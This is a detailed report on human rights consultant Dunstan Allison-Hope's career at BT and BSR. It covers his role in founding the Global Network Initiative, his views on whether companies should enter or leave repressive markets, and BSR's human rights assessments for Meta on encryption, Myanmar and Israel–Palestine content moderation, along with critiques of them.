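# Dunstan Allison-Hope: career and human rights work with technology companies

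## Career: from BT to BSR to independent consulting

Dunstan Allison-Hope spent five years in the sustainability team at BT, the British telecommunications company. He then worked from 2004 to 2024 at BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit membership organisation that advises companies on their social and environmental conduct, where he led human rights work with technology companies. Since 2024 he has been an independent consultant, advising technology companies on human rights.

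His clients have included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and AT&T. By his own count in *25 Insights, 25 Years* (Allison-Hope, 2024), he has carried out more than 120 human rights assessments, and later biographies repeat the figure. A human rights assessment is a point-in-time study of how a company, product, policy or market entry affects people's rights, and it ends with recommendations.

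Technology companies hired him largely because they lacked this knowledge. Allison Hope (2013), in *My Wish List for the Information and Communications Technology Industry*, observed that human rights experts tend to know less about technology and technology experts less about human rights, and his job was to work between the two. Regulation later gave companies a more pressing reason to hire him, and in 2022 and 2023 he took part in the first risk assessments under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and in others under Britain's Online Safety Act.

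### What BSR is, and what the UN Guiding Principles require

BSR says it has nearly 250 member companies, including Amazon and Meta. Its published dues range from $16,000 a year for companies with revenue under $5 billion to $47,000 for those with $50 billion or more, and members get a third off standard consulting rates. According to BSR's *Consolidated Financial Report*, it took in $38.9 million in 2024, the year Allison-Hope left, including $24.9 million from consulting and $9.2 million from dues. In 2025 consulting fell to $19.5 million out of $31.7 million, while dues hardly changed. Foundation grants made up most of the rest in both years.

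Companies pay BSR for the assessments they commission, and may well be dues-paying members too. Readers may want to keep this in mind, though it is normal for consultants and doesn't make the findings wrong.

Most of these assessments are based on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), or UNGPs. The UNGPs have three pillars: states must protect human rights, companies must respect them, and victims must have access to remedy. They create no new obligations in international law, but they set a standard of conduct, beyond what national law requires, for every business regardless of size or sector.

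Respecting rights, in this sense, requires a company to have a public policy commitment, a way to remedy any harm it causes or contributes to, and human rights due diligence. Due diligence is the continuing process of identifying the harm a company may do to people's rights, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action works and reporting on it. An assessment carries out the first of these steps once. Since no company can deal with everything at once, it ranks the possible harms by salience, meaning how grave, widespread, hard to repair and likely they are. The ranking is based on risk to people, which may be quite different from risk to the company.

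Suppose a company develops facial-recognition software and a police force wants to buy it. Before the sale, the company should work out who could suffer, such as demonstrators or people the software tends to misidentify, and consult them, or credible experts if it can't reach them directly. It might then write limits on use into the contract or leave out certain features. If the police then use the software to round up peaceful protesters, the harm is directly linked to the company's product, even though the company did not make the arrests. The company should use whatever leverage it has over the police force. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing what harm leaving might cause. If the company had customised the software to pick out protesters, it would probably have contributed to the harm, and would have to stop contributing and help remedy it. Much of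 the argument in real cases is about how closely a company was involved in the harm.

The example also distinguishes between the developer, which builds a technology, and the deployer, the company or government that uses it. Most of Allison-Hope's clients have been developers.

### Student letters, B&Q and BT

Allison-Hope came to this work through activism. As a student in Britain in the mid-1990s, he wrote to around twenty global brands to complain about climate change, human rights and labour conditions. Most ignored him, and a fair number sent publicity material. The home-improvement chain B&Q sent its first sustainability report, *How Green is My Hammer*, which described the company's efforts to set forestry standards for its whole industry. Allison-Hope credits the report with changing his life, because it showed him that he could pursue his activism by working with business. Until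 then he had seen regulation as the main way to bring about change, and he never stopped supporting it. He describes himself as friendlier to business than his colleagues in politics were, and friendlier to regulation than his colleagues in companies.

He took a master's degree in sustainable development through Forum for the Future, a British charity, and BT hired him in 1999. He helped establish the company's first supplier code of conduct in 2001 and 2002, and wrote its first four sustainability reports. He also joined early discussions in Brussels about what the EU should expect of responsible companies.

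### Twenty years of job titles at BSR

On 17 May 2004 he flew from London to San Francisco on a one-way ticket to join BSR. He had never been to the United States. *A Letter from San Francisco*, written exactly seven years later and available on BSR's website, describes the move and his original task of engaging the world's largest technology companies on sustainability. In those years he helped set up the electronics industry's supply-chain coalition and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a body through which companies, civil society groups, investors and academics uphold principles on free expression and privacy.

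By July 2010 he was managing director of the information and communications technology practice, according to an interview with him in *The Big Responsibilities of Big Business* (Dienel, 2010). In May 2011 he handed the technology portfolio to a new director, Vijay Kanal, and moved to another role. His March 2013 byline lists him as managing director of advisory services. He had also run the heavy manufacturing practice by 2017, when BSR described it as a previous post in a conference biography, but no biography gives the years.

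In 2017 he was still a managing director and now led the team of directors who oversaw all six of BSR's areas of expertise. His remit later narrowed to human rights, women's empowerment and inclusive economy, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Dunstan Allison-Hope*, an undated profile that mentions papers from 2018 and so dates from that year or later. He was a vice president by about early 2022, nearly eighteen years after joining, though the date of the promotion is uncertain.

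"Senior advisor" is the hardest of his titles to date. BSR's web page for a 2023 assessment of the streaming service Twitch gives him that title, but so does the 2011 letter, from a time when he was running a practice. BSR evidently updates authors' titles on old pages. He most likely became senior advisor at the very end of his employment or in some arrangement after it.

### The second strand: sustainability reporting

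Alongside human rights, Allison-Hope has worked throughout his career on what companies disclose about their effects on people and the environment, which was how he entered the field. At BT he wrote what he describes as the first integrated sustainability report, covering social, economic and environmental effects in one publication. He says he also made the first content index for the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which sets voluntary reporting standards. The index is a table showing where in a report to find each item of the standard.

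At BSR he helped General Electric write its first sustainability report, in 2005. He recalls that other American companies reasoned that if reporting was acceptable for GE, it was acceptable for them. Around the same time he led the first materiality assessments at GE and Hitachi. Companies use these assessments to decide which issues matter enough to disclose.

In 2010, Hope published *Big Business, Big Responsibilities* (Wales, Gorman and Hope, 2010) with Andy Wales, who ran sustainable development at the brewer SABMiller, and Matthew Gorman, who ran corporate responsibility at the airport operator BAA. The three had met on the Forum for the Future master's course. They concluded that big business had changed for the better but not yet enough. They argued that companies share the risks of problems like water scarcity and so should share responsibility for them, that collaboration works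 better than acting alone, and that government has to supply new regulation and fiscal incentives. They also wanted companies to treat sustainability as a source of innovation. They wrote as insiders who had made their careers in this field and concluded that they should stay in it, so they are not the most detached judges of it. The endorsements in BSR's press release for the book, *Big Business, Big Responsibilities Provides Insider View on Business' Role* (2010), include one from BSR's own chief executive.

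The book also concluded that sustainability disclosure should be as regular and comparable as financial disclosure, and this became something of a campaign. Allison-Hope offered a first model in *A Proposal for the Future of Sustainability Reporting* (2016), and in February 2017 BSR launched the Future of Reporting group for company report-writers to develop such ideas. According to BSR's *Calling All Sustainability Reporting Practitioners* (2017), members would talk monthly by phone, meet twice a year, question the standard-setters and publish a joint view. One idea was to add a short explanation of the context to each performance figure, so that readers could sensibly compare quite different companies.

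In November 2017 he made the proposal more concrete in BSR's *The Sustainability Form 10-K*, which called for a sustainability equivalent of the Form 10-K that American listed companies file each year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every 10-K has the same parts in the same order, so an analyst knows where to look, whereas sustainability reports vary in structure. The equivalent would have a fixed structure and numbering, with a list of risks and opportunities, a description of governance, an analysis of performance and a statement of results.

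He answered four objections to the plan. The first was that such information belongs in the real 10-K. He agreed that some of it does, but said that much of what campaigners or communities want to know is not material to investors. The second was that the plan cut against "integrated reporting", which combines financial and sustainability matters in one account of how a company creates value. He replied that integrated reports are meant to be concise, while a 10-K is meant to be detailed. The third was that the GRI content index already did the job. Allison-Hope, who says he made the first one, replied that most indexes were long lists of links. The fourth was that a standard form looked old-fashioned in the age of social media. He thought it would free companies to present their strategy in livelier ways elsewhere.

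The replies are reasonable, but they leave out enforcement. The 10-K is uniform because the law requires it, and the 2017 proposal did not specify who would require the new form. He addressed that question in articles in 2021 and 2022 on what the SEC could mandate, and by 2024 he was looking mainly to new European rules. By then he also wanted companies to list risks to people in the same format they use for risks to the business. For example, a social media company would state that terrorist content may be available on its platform and explain how that could affect people. He noticed that companies hardly ever publish their human rights risks, though they readily publish their human rights policies.

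He has been somewhat inconsistent about what reporting is for. In 2024 he wrote that better performance had always been a side effect of reporting, not its main purpose, and that critics who fault it for failing to change companies are attacking a claim nobody made. Yet the 2017 launch notice, which BSR includes among his publications, gives improved company performance as one of reporting's two main objectives, so the critics had more basis for their complaint than he acknowledges.

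### Colleagues

Allison-Hope did much of this work with others. Allison-Hope, Morris and Lemos (2018) drew on the Future of Reporting group's meetings to write a briefing on the difficulties report-writers face. Jonathan Morris was an associate director for technology sectors and Martin Lemos was a manager. BSR now lists both as former staff.

Allison-Hope's most regular co-authors on technology and human rights were Hannah Darnton and Lindsey Andersen. BSR describes Darnton as a specialist in due diligence on emerging technologies such as generative AI and facial recognition. By 2018 she and Allison-Hope were writing together about AI and the use of technology against human trafficking, and in 2019 they wrote about Google. In BSR's list of Andersen's publications, her first work with him is a 2020 report on decision-making. Their later joint work includes the assessment of the Global Internet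 Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, and articles on BSR's assessments for Meta. All three worked on the *Twitch Human Rights Impact Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) and on that year's assessment of Lantern, a child-safety programme run by the Tech Coalition, another industry body.

BSR's page for the Twitch study lists Darnton and Andersen as current staff, but it also lists Allison-Hope as a current senior advisor, so it is weak evidence of who works there in late 2026.

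### Leaving BSR, and the present role

Allison-Hope wrote *25 Insights, 25 Years* in March 2024, as he was leaving BSR to go freelance. He wanted to set down what he had learned and start a discussion. The paper gives a page to each of its 25 points, five each on business and human rights, technology, reporting, public policy and the field as a whole, and ends with a year-by-year list of his work. He deliberately relied on experience alone, without research or interviews, and stated that the views were his and not necessarily BSR's, so the paper is a very good guide to what he thinks. It is also the fullest record of what he did, but it is his own account, and several of the "firsts" above rely on it.

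A month later he joined the Global Network Initiative (GNI) as an independent expert, in the part of its membership reserved for academics. In *GNI Welcomes New Member* (2024), its executive director, Jason Pielemeier, counted him "among the founders of the tech and business and human rights community". Allison-Hope had helped create the GNI, so some warmth in the welcome is to be expected.

It is unclear whether he still has a formal role at BSR. In August 2026, his biography on BSR's website still listed him as an advisor to BSR and its member companies, but BSR's page for the 2018 reporting briefing lists him as "Former Senior Advisor". He may still do occasional work for BSR without holding a title there, or one of the pages may be out of date.

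Sancroft's biography, *Dunstan Allison-Hope*, gives the clearest account of his current work. As of June 2026, he was an independent consultant on technology, human rights and disclosure, an adviser at the sustainability consultancy Sancroft, and a board member of the Christchurch Call Foundation, with no sign of a change since. The foundation continues an effort that Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, began after the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch. It brings together governments, social media companies and civil society to keep extremist content off the internet, the NZ Herald reported when Christopher Luxon, by then prime minister, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced it. The foundation has been a registered charity since May 2024, but its entry in the New Zealand Charities Register, *The Christchurch Call Foundation*, withholds its officers' names,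 so this report relies on Sancroft's biography for his board membership.

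## How technology and human rights became the focus, 2004 to 2016

Allison-Hope already knew about suppliers and sustainability reports when he joined BSR. In his first big project there, in 2004 and 2005, he co-facilitated the creation of the Electronic Industry Citizenship Coalition (EICC), now the Responsible Business Alliance. The large electronics brands bought from many of the same factories, but each had its own rules for them. The EICC gave them a common supplier code covering labour, health and safety, the environment, business ethics and the management systems a factory needs to follow the other rules. The labour section, for example, barred forced and child labour and limited working hours. BSR later counted more than 100 companies in the coalition. Allison-Hope says little about his own role beyond "co-facilitate", but much of it was presumably getting competitors to agree on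 a text.

The code covered only how companies made electronics. Few people in his field worried about what governments did with the technology afterwards. The usual view then was that technology did good and that the internet would open up closed societies. Allison-Hope found this so limiting that he almost left technology for the energy industry. He doesn't say when, but it was probably before November 2005, when a group of internet companies phoned BSR for help with privacy and free expression.

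### China and the founding of the Global Network Initiative

The companies had good reason to call. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data about a journalist, Shi Tao, which led to his arrest and conviction. Google was about to open google.cn, a search engine that complied with Chinese censorship. The government gave Google no list of forbidden terms, so the company worked out for itself what to filter. A search for "Tiananmen Square" returned pictures of tanks on Google's American site and pictures of landmarks on the Chinese one, according to the Belfer Center's *Google and Global Ethics*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that took part in the talks that followed, wrote that trust between internet companies and human rights groups was at an all-time low by 2006 (EFF 2013).

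Supply-chain experience was of limited use here. Allison-Hope (2018), in *Innovation in Business and Human Rights*, recalls someone explaining at a 2006 meeting that corporate responsibility specialists were used to mostly good laws that governments under-enforced, but now faced mostly bad laws that governments over-enforced. A supplier code can achieve a lot by holding factories to local law, but for an internet company in China, the human rights problem came from obeying local law.

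BSR and Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society convened the first meeting at BSR's San Francisco office in February 2006, and Google, Microsoft, Vodafone and Yahoo attended. BSR and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, then ran the negotiations, which human rights groups, academics and investors also joined. Amnesty International announced in January 2007 that it would take part, but warned that it would keep campaigning against companies that colluded in abuses. The parties at first disagreed strongly on basic questions, such as whether a censored service is better than none.

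They reached agreement in October 2008 and launched the GNI, with Google, Microsoft and Yahoo as its first company members. Vodafone had been at the first meeting but did not join until March 2017. BSR did the GNI's work until the GNI became a separate legal entity in 2010, and Allison-Hope handed over to its first executive director, Susan Morgan, that July. By then he had helped run 22 in-person meetings, he wrote in BSR's *What Does the Global Network Initiative Tell Us* (2010), and he described the November 2005 phone call as life-changing.

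People often ask Allison-Hope how such mistrustful parties came to agree. He credits the individuals involved, who got to know each other, joked, talked during the breaks, and found that they agreed more than their employers' positions suggested. Some then had to be brave enough to persuade their organisations. He says he can't tell whether people find this answer enlightening or disappointing.

That explanation is probably true, but it can't be complete, because Amnesty's negotiators sat through the same meetings and still refused to sign. The companies also had an outside reason to settle. Campaigners were pressing for American legislation against internet repression, and the companies may have preferred a voluntary code to a law.

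### What a member company undertakes

Suppose the police in an authoritarian country ask an email provider who owns an account. Under the current text of the Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, the company should insist that the police follow their own country's legal procedure. It should ask for the demand in writing, with the legal basis and the name, title and signature of the official responsible. If the law allows an oral demand, the company should keep a record of it. The company should then interpret the demand as narrowly as it can, for instance by handing over data only on users inside that country.

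If the demand still looks too broad or unlawful, the company can ask the authorities to change it, seek help from human rights bodies or other parts of the government, or go to court. The guidelines call for these steps only "in appropriate cases and circumstances", and say that no company can challenge every demand. Companies can consider the likelihood of success, the cost and the severity of the case when deciding which demands to challenge.

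Demands to remove content go through much the same process. The company must also tell users clearly when it has blocked something because of a government demand, why, and on whose authority. These steps don't guarantee that the account holder stays safe or the content stays up. If the demand is lawful under a bad law and the courts don't help, the company may well comply.

Companies that join the Global Network Initiative (GNI) agree to outside checks on how they apply its principles. According to the GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, an accredited assessor reviews each company's procedures and a set of real cases every two to three years. The company can correct factual errors and suggest redactions before the report goes to the GNI's board, which includes non-company members. The board then decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to apply the principles and is improving. A company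 that falls short may have to take corrective steps or undergo a special review, and the board can ultimately expel it.

Assessors may not take a job with the company, or do other GNI work for it, for 12 months after the assessment. Fifteen companies are due for assessment in the 2024–26 cycle. The public never sees the individual reports, only a summary in which most cases are anonymous.

"Good-faith efforts" is a fairly forgiving standard. The GNI defends it on the grounds that its largest members receive thousands of government requests a year, more than any board could check. That is fair, but it means users can learn little from a pass about how the company handled any particular request.

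### Objections to the GNI

Several organisations rejected the GNI early on. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders withdrew after almost two years of talks. Amnesty International (2008) declined to endorse the final texts on the day of the launch, arguing that ambiguous language left companies too many loopholes and that the parties had put off hard questions about compliance. It added that voluntary schemes that cannot hold companies to account can become public relations tools, and that legislation was also needed. European Digital Rights, an association of digital rights groups, discussed joining in 2010 but found no support among its members.

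Groups that stayed thought an imperfect standard was better than none. The Committee to Protect Journalists called the principles an important first step (CPJ 2008). When critics pointed out in 2011 that there were still only three member companies, Human Rights First replied that the initiative should be judged by whether its members' business decisions lived up to their promises, not by how many had joined. There is some evidence that those decisions did. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*, Google published the first transparency report by a technology company in 2010 and named its GNI commitment as one of the reasons.

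EFF's departure in October 2013 was more damaging, because EFF had been a member from the start. Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency had shown that companies were receiving secret orders they could not discuss, even in confidential GNI meetings. EFF concluded that even an independent audit would not uncover how such orders had affected a company's security, and that it could no longer put its name to joint statements. Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative* reported the GNI's reply that government secrecy made its work more important than ever. That may be true, but it doesn't address EFF's objection, which was about whether anyone could rely on the assessments. EFF still gave the GNI and similar efforts much of the credit for companies' greater awareness of censorship and surveillance.

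The next to leave was the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which had helped negotiate the GNI's founding. Its *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016) gives as the immediate cause the admission of seven telecommunications companies as observers, on terms the centre thought premature. The centre also complained more broadly that members had no shared idea of what to expect of companies, and that the board had retreated from checking whether they complied. It thought the budget, well under $1 million, was far too small. All seven companies, including Telenor and Telia, became full members the following year. The GNI has continued its assessments, so it did not abandon checking altogether, but it still keeps each company's results confidential.

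Allison-Hope called initiatives like the GNI necessary but not sufficient. In 2010 he wrote that the GNI needed members from beyond the internet industry and from outside the United States and northern Europe, and that influencing governments remained a huge challenge. EFF's resignation in 2013, which concerned the US government, lent some support to his point about governments.

### The first assessments under the UN Guiding Principles

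When the GNI was written, there was no general standard for companies and human rights. Allison-Hope at first saw the UNGPs, which arrived in 2011, as one more new standard to check his methods against, but they changed almost everything he worked on. The GNI deals with only two rights, while the UNGPs cover all of them, so an assessor who works through the full list can find harms that nobody had in mind at the start. Allison-Hope says this happened countless times.

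He carried out some of the first assessments based on the UNGPs in 2011 and 2012, though he doesn't name the companies. He then did due diligence for Telenor, the Norwegian telecommunications company, before it invested in Myanmar in 2012 and 2013, and led an assessment of the Swedish company Telia's withdrawal from its Eurasian markets in 2015 and 2016. Most of what he has argued about since concerns the questions these two companies faced about how to enter or leave difficult countries.

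### Whether to enter, stay or leave

He already held this position by March 2010, when Google closed its Chinese search engine. Human rights organisations, which had condemned the company for entering China four years earlier, praised it for leaving. In *Google and China* (2010), Aron Cramer, BSR's chief executive, and Allison Hope argued that this view was too simple. They wrote that leaving a country looks good in the West but may do nothing for the people who live there. In all but the worst cases, they thought a company should be judged by how it behaves in the country, for example by whether it understands its effects on human rights and works with sympathetic officials to improve matters. They did not say whether Google was right to leave.

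By 2024 Allison-Hope had turned this into a claim about who wants what. People outside a country, he wrote, tend to stress the risks of doing business there and urge companies to leave or stay out. People inside more often see value in well-run companies and stress the risks of their leaving. The UNGPs tell companies to consult the people directly affected first, so the insiders should count for more. A company that leaves may also make way for one that cares less about rights. He wanted a clearer idea of how to "remain responsibly", which might include sharing information privately with trusted local groups where publicity could bring retaliation, or working with diplomats towards reform. He accepted that leaving is sometimes right. (He also misdated Google's departure from China to 2006, the year it entered, which is the sort of slip one expects in a paper written from experience alone.)

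The evidence for this pattern is mostly his own experience. Myanmar in 2012 fits it loosely. As the United States suspended sanctions, the U.S. Campaign for Burma warned that Myanmar had no laws to stop investments from harming local communities. BSR's *Myanmar Asian Tiger or Resource Rich Failing State* reported that the people BSR consulted saw "daunting challenges, as well as vast opportunities". But BSR was advising companies on investing there, and people who agree to talk to an investor's consultant may be more likely than most to welcome investment. Under a repressive government, many of those worst affected can't speak freely, and those who have fled count as outsiders.

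Cramer and Allison-Hope also acknowledged clear exceptions. In BSR's version of their article, they noted that companies have often left a country because legitimate local movements called for mass divestment. Apartheid South Africa is the obvious example.

The point about who takes over is stronger, and Telia's withdrawal supports it. Telia announced in 2015 that it would leave Eurasia, after a bribery scandal over its entry into Uzbekistan. It later sold its Uzbek business to the state and its Kazakh one to a state-controlled operator. In both countries, the government that might demand customers' data gained control of the company holding it. An assessment can't prevent this if no better buyer exists, but it can make the seller consider what happens to customers and their data. The GNI's guidelines include both entering and leaving a market among the occasions for an impact assessment.

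Telenor's departure from Myanmar was a harder test. The army seized power in February 2021, and that July Telenor agreed to sell its business there to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. Telenor later explained that it was under pressure to switch on interception equipment, which it would not do. The Dutch research organisation SOMO, acting for 474 Myanmar civil society groups, complained to the Norwegian body that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. SOMO argued that Telenor was leaving irresponsibly and putting its customers at risk. The sale closed in March 2022, and Shwe Byain Phyu, a local company with reported links to the military, became the majority owner.

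Allison-Hope cites the rush to leave Myanmar as a prime example of an exit that may have left the people affected worse off. The outcome supports him on who took over, but it is less clear that it supports staying. The 474 groups objected to how Telenor left and to whom it sold, which isn't the same as wanting it to stay and run the regime's wiretaps. If Telenor could have stayed only by switching on the equipment, it probably had no way to "remain responsibly", and the useful questions were about the buyer and the data. Allison-Hope's own due diligence, done before Telenor invested, could hardly have settled those questions eight years later. He gives a coup as an example of an event that puts an assessment out of date.

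## The human rights assessments: method, main cases and criticism

Allison-Hope spent much of his time from 2016 to 2023 on human rights assessments for technology companies. By his own account, they covered whole companies, products such as facial recognition, decisions to enter or leave a market, content policies and industry bodies. Most seem to have stayed private. BSR's list of his publications includes only about ten of them, and about half of those were for Meta (Facebook until October 2021). Outsiders can therefore judge the method only from the assessments that clients agreed to make public.

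### How an assessment works

The encryption assessment for Meta covered the company's plan, announced in March 2019, to extend end-to-end encryption from WhatsApp to Messenger and Instagram's direct messages. This kind of encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Meta would no longer be able to give the contents of messages to the police unless a user had reported them. It would also no longer be able to find known child abuse images by comparing the pictures and videos people sent with a database.

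In October 2019, Meta commissioned BSR to assess the human rights impact of expanding end-to-end encryption. Lindsey Andersen, Allison-Hope and Michaela Lee worked on the assessment until September 2021, and BSR published it in April 2022 as *Meta's Expansion of End-to-End Encryption*. Meta was still designing the system, so the three had a chance to influence the design but couldn't assess the finished product.

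They first read Meta's documents, some of them confidential, and interviewed its staff. They then checked the plan against the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, eight UN treaties and the eight core conventions of the International Labour Organization. The full list included freedom of movement, non-discrimination, taking part in government and sharing in the benefits of science, as well as privacy and security, which people have set against each other in arguments about encryption for decades.

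Meta had more than 2.8 billion users, so instead of interviewing the people affected, BSR interviewed academics and organisations that knew about their interests, such as privacy advocates, child protection groups and human trafficking specialists. BSR could presumably have interviewed some users as well, and it suggested that future assessments might do so. The omission is harder to overlook because Allison-Hope later took the view that the people directly affected should count for more than outsiders.

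Ranking harms by salience proved less useful than the theory suggests, because almost any harm on a service this large could reach a great many people, and its severity varied from case to case. BSR left out likelihood because nearly all the risks were highly likely and many already existed on WhatsApp. It paid more attention to who would be harmed, including children, dissidents and people with cheap phones.

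It also considered how closely Meta would be involved in the benefits and harms of encryption. Encryption directly gives users privacy, while most of the harm comes from people who abuse the service. Under the UNGPs, Meta still had to address that harm and could not use the benefits to offset it.

Meta and outside experts commented on a draft before BSR finalised it. Readers have no way to tell whether the comments from Meta, BSR's client, corrected mistakes or softened the text.

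### When privacy and child safety conflict

The UNGPs don't explain what a company should do when two rights conflict. BSR adapted an approach from human rights courts and called it "counterbalancing". The assessor considers restricting each right in turn and asks whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, whether anything less intrusive would work, whether the burden is proportionate, and whether it would fall unfairly on some groups. The assessor also looks for another way to uphold the core of the restricted right. Allison-Hope's later list of these principles also includes legality, which usually means that a restriction must be based on a clear rule.

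BSR first considered restricting everyone's privacy to protect children, either by not encrypting messages or by scanning them for abuse images. The aim is legitimate, but Meta could fight grooming in other ways, such as by looking for adults who contact many children they don't know or making it easier to report them. Leaving everyone's messages unencrypted would therefore be unnecessary and disproportionate. It would also harm people who lacked the money or knowledge to switch to a safer service.

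The case for encrypting without any scanning also had a serious weakness. Victims suffer again each time someone shares an image of their abuse, and behavioural signals can't fully stop this. BSR accepted that fully stopping it would require detecting and blocking the images. If Meta had a workable way to do that without breaking the encryption, refusing to use it would be hard to justify.

No such method existed. The nearest candidate was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data while it is still encrypted. Meta's research found that processing one message this way would take around 20 million seconds, or more than seven months. BSR concluded that Meta should go ahead with encryption, rely on signals and user reports for now, and keep researching ways to scan.

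BSR also warned that once Meta had shown it could scan encrypted messages for one kind of content, governments might order it to scan for others, including criticism of themselves. BSR thought this risk serious enough that Meta could reasonably refuse to scan even if the technology worked. It considered limiting encryption to adults, but that would take protection away from teenagers whose physical safety might depend on it.

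BSR reasoned carefully and presented the child protection case more fairly than many defenders of encryption do. But besides the tests, its answer also depended on a technical fact, for which it relied partly on Meta, and on a forecast of how governments would behave. Someone who thought the forecast too pessimistic could apply the same tests and favour scanning as soon as it became feasible.

Meta (2022) agreed to carry out 34 of BSR's 45 recommendations and parts of four more, promised to study six and rejected one. Meta noted that BSR's proposed safeguards were broadly consistent with an approach Meta had adopted in December 2021, so it had already planned part of what it agreed to. It took a firmer position on scanning than BSR, calling any scanning that reveals a message's content without the users' consent "fundamentally incompatible" with end-to-end encryption.

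### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook commissioned the Myanmar assessment in 2018, after the army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya minority. The company had about 20 million users in the country and no staff there. BSR worked from May to September, visited Myanmar twice and consulted around 60 people, whose names it withheld for their safety. According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), Facebook paid for the work and BSR kept editorial control.

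BSR gave the highest priority to the right to life and security, because people were using Facebook to spread hatred and incite violence. It also warned that vague laws let the authorities prosecute users for their posts, and that Facebook could not solve these problems alone. Its summary lists 29 key recommendations, including that Facebook adopt a human rights policy, publish enforcement figures for Myanmar, look into preserving deleted posts as evidence and prepare for the 2020 election.

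Facebook published the assessment in full that November. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Alex Warofka, a manager at the company, conceded that it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence (Warofka, 2018). The company agreed to publish more data and was preserving material from the accounts and pages it had removed, for use by investigators (Facebook, 2018). It later adopted a corporate human rights policy.

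The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018) praised the decision to publish in full. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the report "anodyne" compared with the work of UN investigators, who had already examined Facebook's part in mass atrocities. It also disputed press accounts that treated the report as a confession.

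The critic had a point, largely because of the assessment's scope. BSR wrote that it was not investigating violations in Myanmar and that judging how well Facebook's policies worked was outside its brief. Yet Warofka cited BSR as acknowledging that Facebook was now taking the right corrective action. Because the assessment did not test whether Facebook's measures worked, it could offer little reassurance about them. The key recommendations also barely cover how Facebook's News Feed chose what to show people. The closest is a proposal to research how hate speech spreads.

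### The Oversight Board, and Israel and Palestine

In 2019 Facebook was setting up the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions to remove or keep content. According to Meta, the company hired BSR to review the plans against human rights standards while still working out the board's structure. BSR published its review that December and a follow-up a year later. Allison-Hope considers this work part of the board's creation, and has since praised how the board applies tests such as necessity and proportionality to real cases.

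In May 2021, evictions of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem set off protests, then Hamas rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. That September, the Oversight Board recommended that an independent body with no ties to either side examine whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta, which had already begun planning a review, chose BSR. BSR may well have had no ties to either side, but it did have ties to Meta, as it was just finishing its encryption work for the company.

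Meta asked BSR for a rapid study rather than a full assessment. BSR finished it in April 2022 and published it in September in Arabic, English and Hebrew. Allison-Hope, Jenny Vaughan (BSR's managing director for human rights) and Andersen announced the results in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (2022).

BSR found that Meta's conduct appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and freedom from discrimination. Relative to the number of users, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew. It had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators shortly before the crisis. It may also have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. In one case, an outsourced worker copied terms from a US Treasury list that included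 the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using to discuss one of Islam's holiest mosques.

Meta also missed incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas. Jewish organisations had recorded antisemitic posts that stayed up, but Meta did not count hate speech by target, so it could not tell whether antisemitism had increased. People BSR interviewed described right-wing Israelis using WhatsApp to organise attacks on Arabs, Jews and journalists.

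BSR found no evidence of intentional bias but several examples of unintentional bias. For instance, Meta's rules against praising listed organisations followed American terrorism law and had no exception for praising such groups in their role as a government. Since Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians could easily break the rules when talking about their own politics.

Campaigners welcomed the findings, but some did not accept the distinction between biased intent and biased results. Access Now, a digital rights group, said the study proved what it had long argued about Meta's censorship. Human Rights Watch (2022) published a joint statement by human rights organisations that commended BSR's work but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". BSR had relied on interviews and on data that Meta supplied, which could reveal unequal results much better than motives,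 so its failure to find intent is weak evidence that there was none. Under the UNGPs, Meta had to remedy the harm whether or not it was intended.

### What Meta did with the 21 recommendations

The Israel and Palestine study has the best public record of follow-up. Meta initially committed to ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, agreed to study six and declined one. In its final update, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16, was still working on one and had stopped work on four.

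The count of 16 is generous because it includes four things Meta had already done by September 2022 and had previously put in a different category. Meta also marks recommendations "complete" when it has carried out only part of them. For example, BSR had asked for more staff and resources for the channels through which trusted organisations report urgent problems. Meta lists this as complete after clarifying what the channels are for and improving the tools, but doesn't mention extra staff.

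Meta made some real changes, but slowly. In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis and more than a year into the Gaza war, it launched a system to send Arabic posts to moderators who know the dialect. It still hasn't published figures on how often governments ask it to remove legal content for breaking Meta's rules. It dropped the plan to count hate speech by target, citing limited resources and other priorities, so the gap BSR found on antisemitism remains. Meta also states that publishing its response does not mean it accepts any of BSR's findings.

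### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

Meta commissioned all four studies. Techdirt's *Social Responsibility Organization Says Meta's Embrace Of Encryption Is Important* argued that this didn't matter much in the encryption case, because BSR would not sacrifice its reputation for one client. The Palestine findings are better evidence of BSR's independence than its reputation is, since they included conclusions Meta can't have welcomed. Payment seems to matter more in the choice of questions. The Israel and Palestine study covered one month, and the Myanmar study did not assess whether Meta's policies worked.

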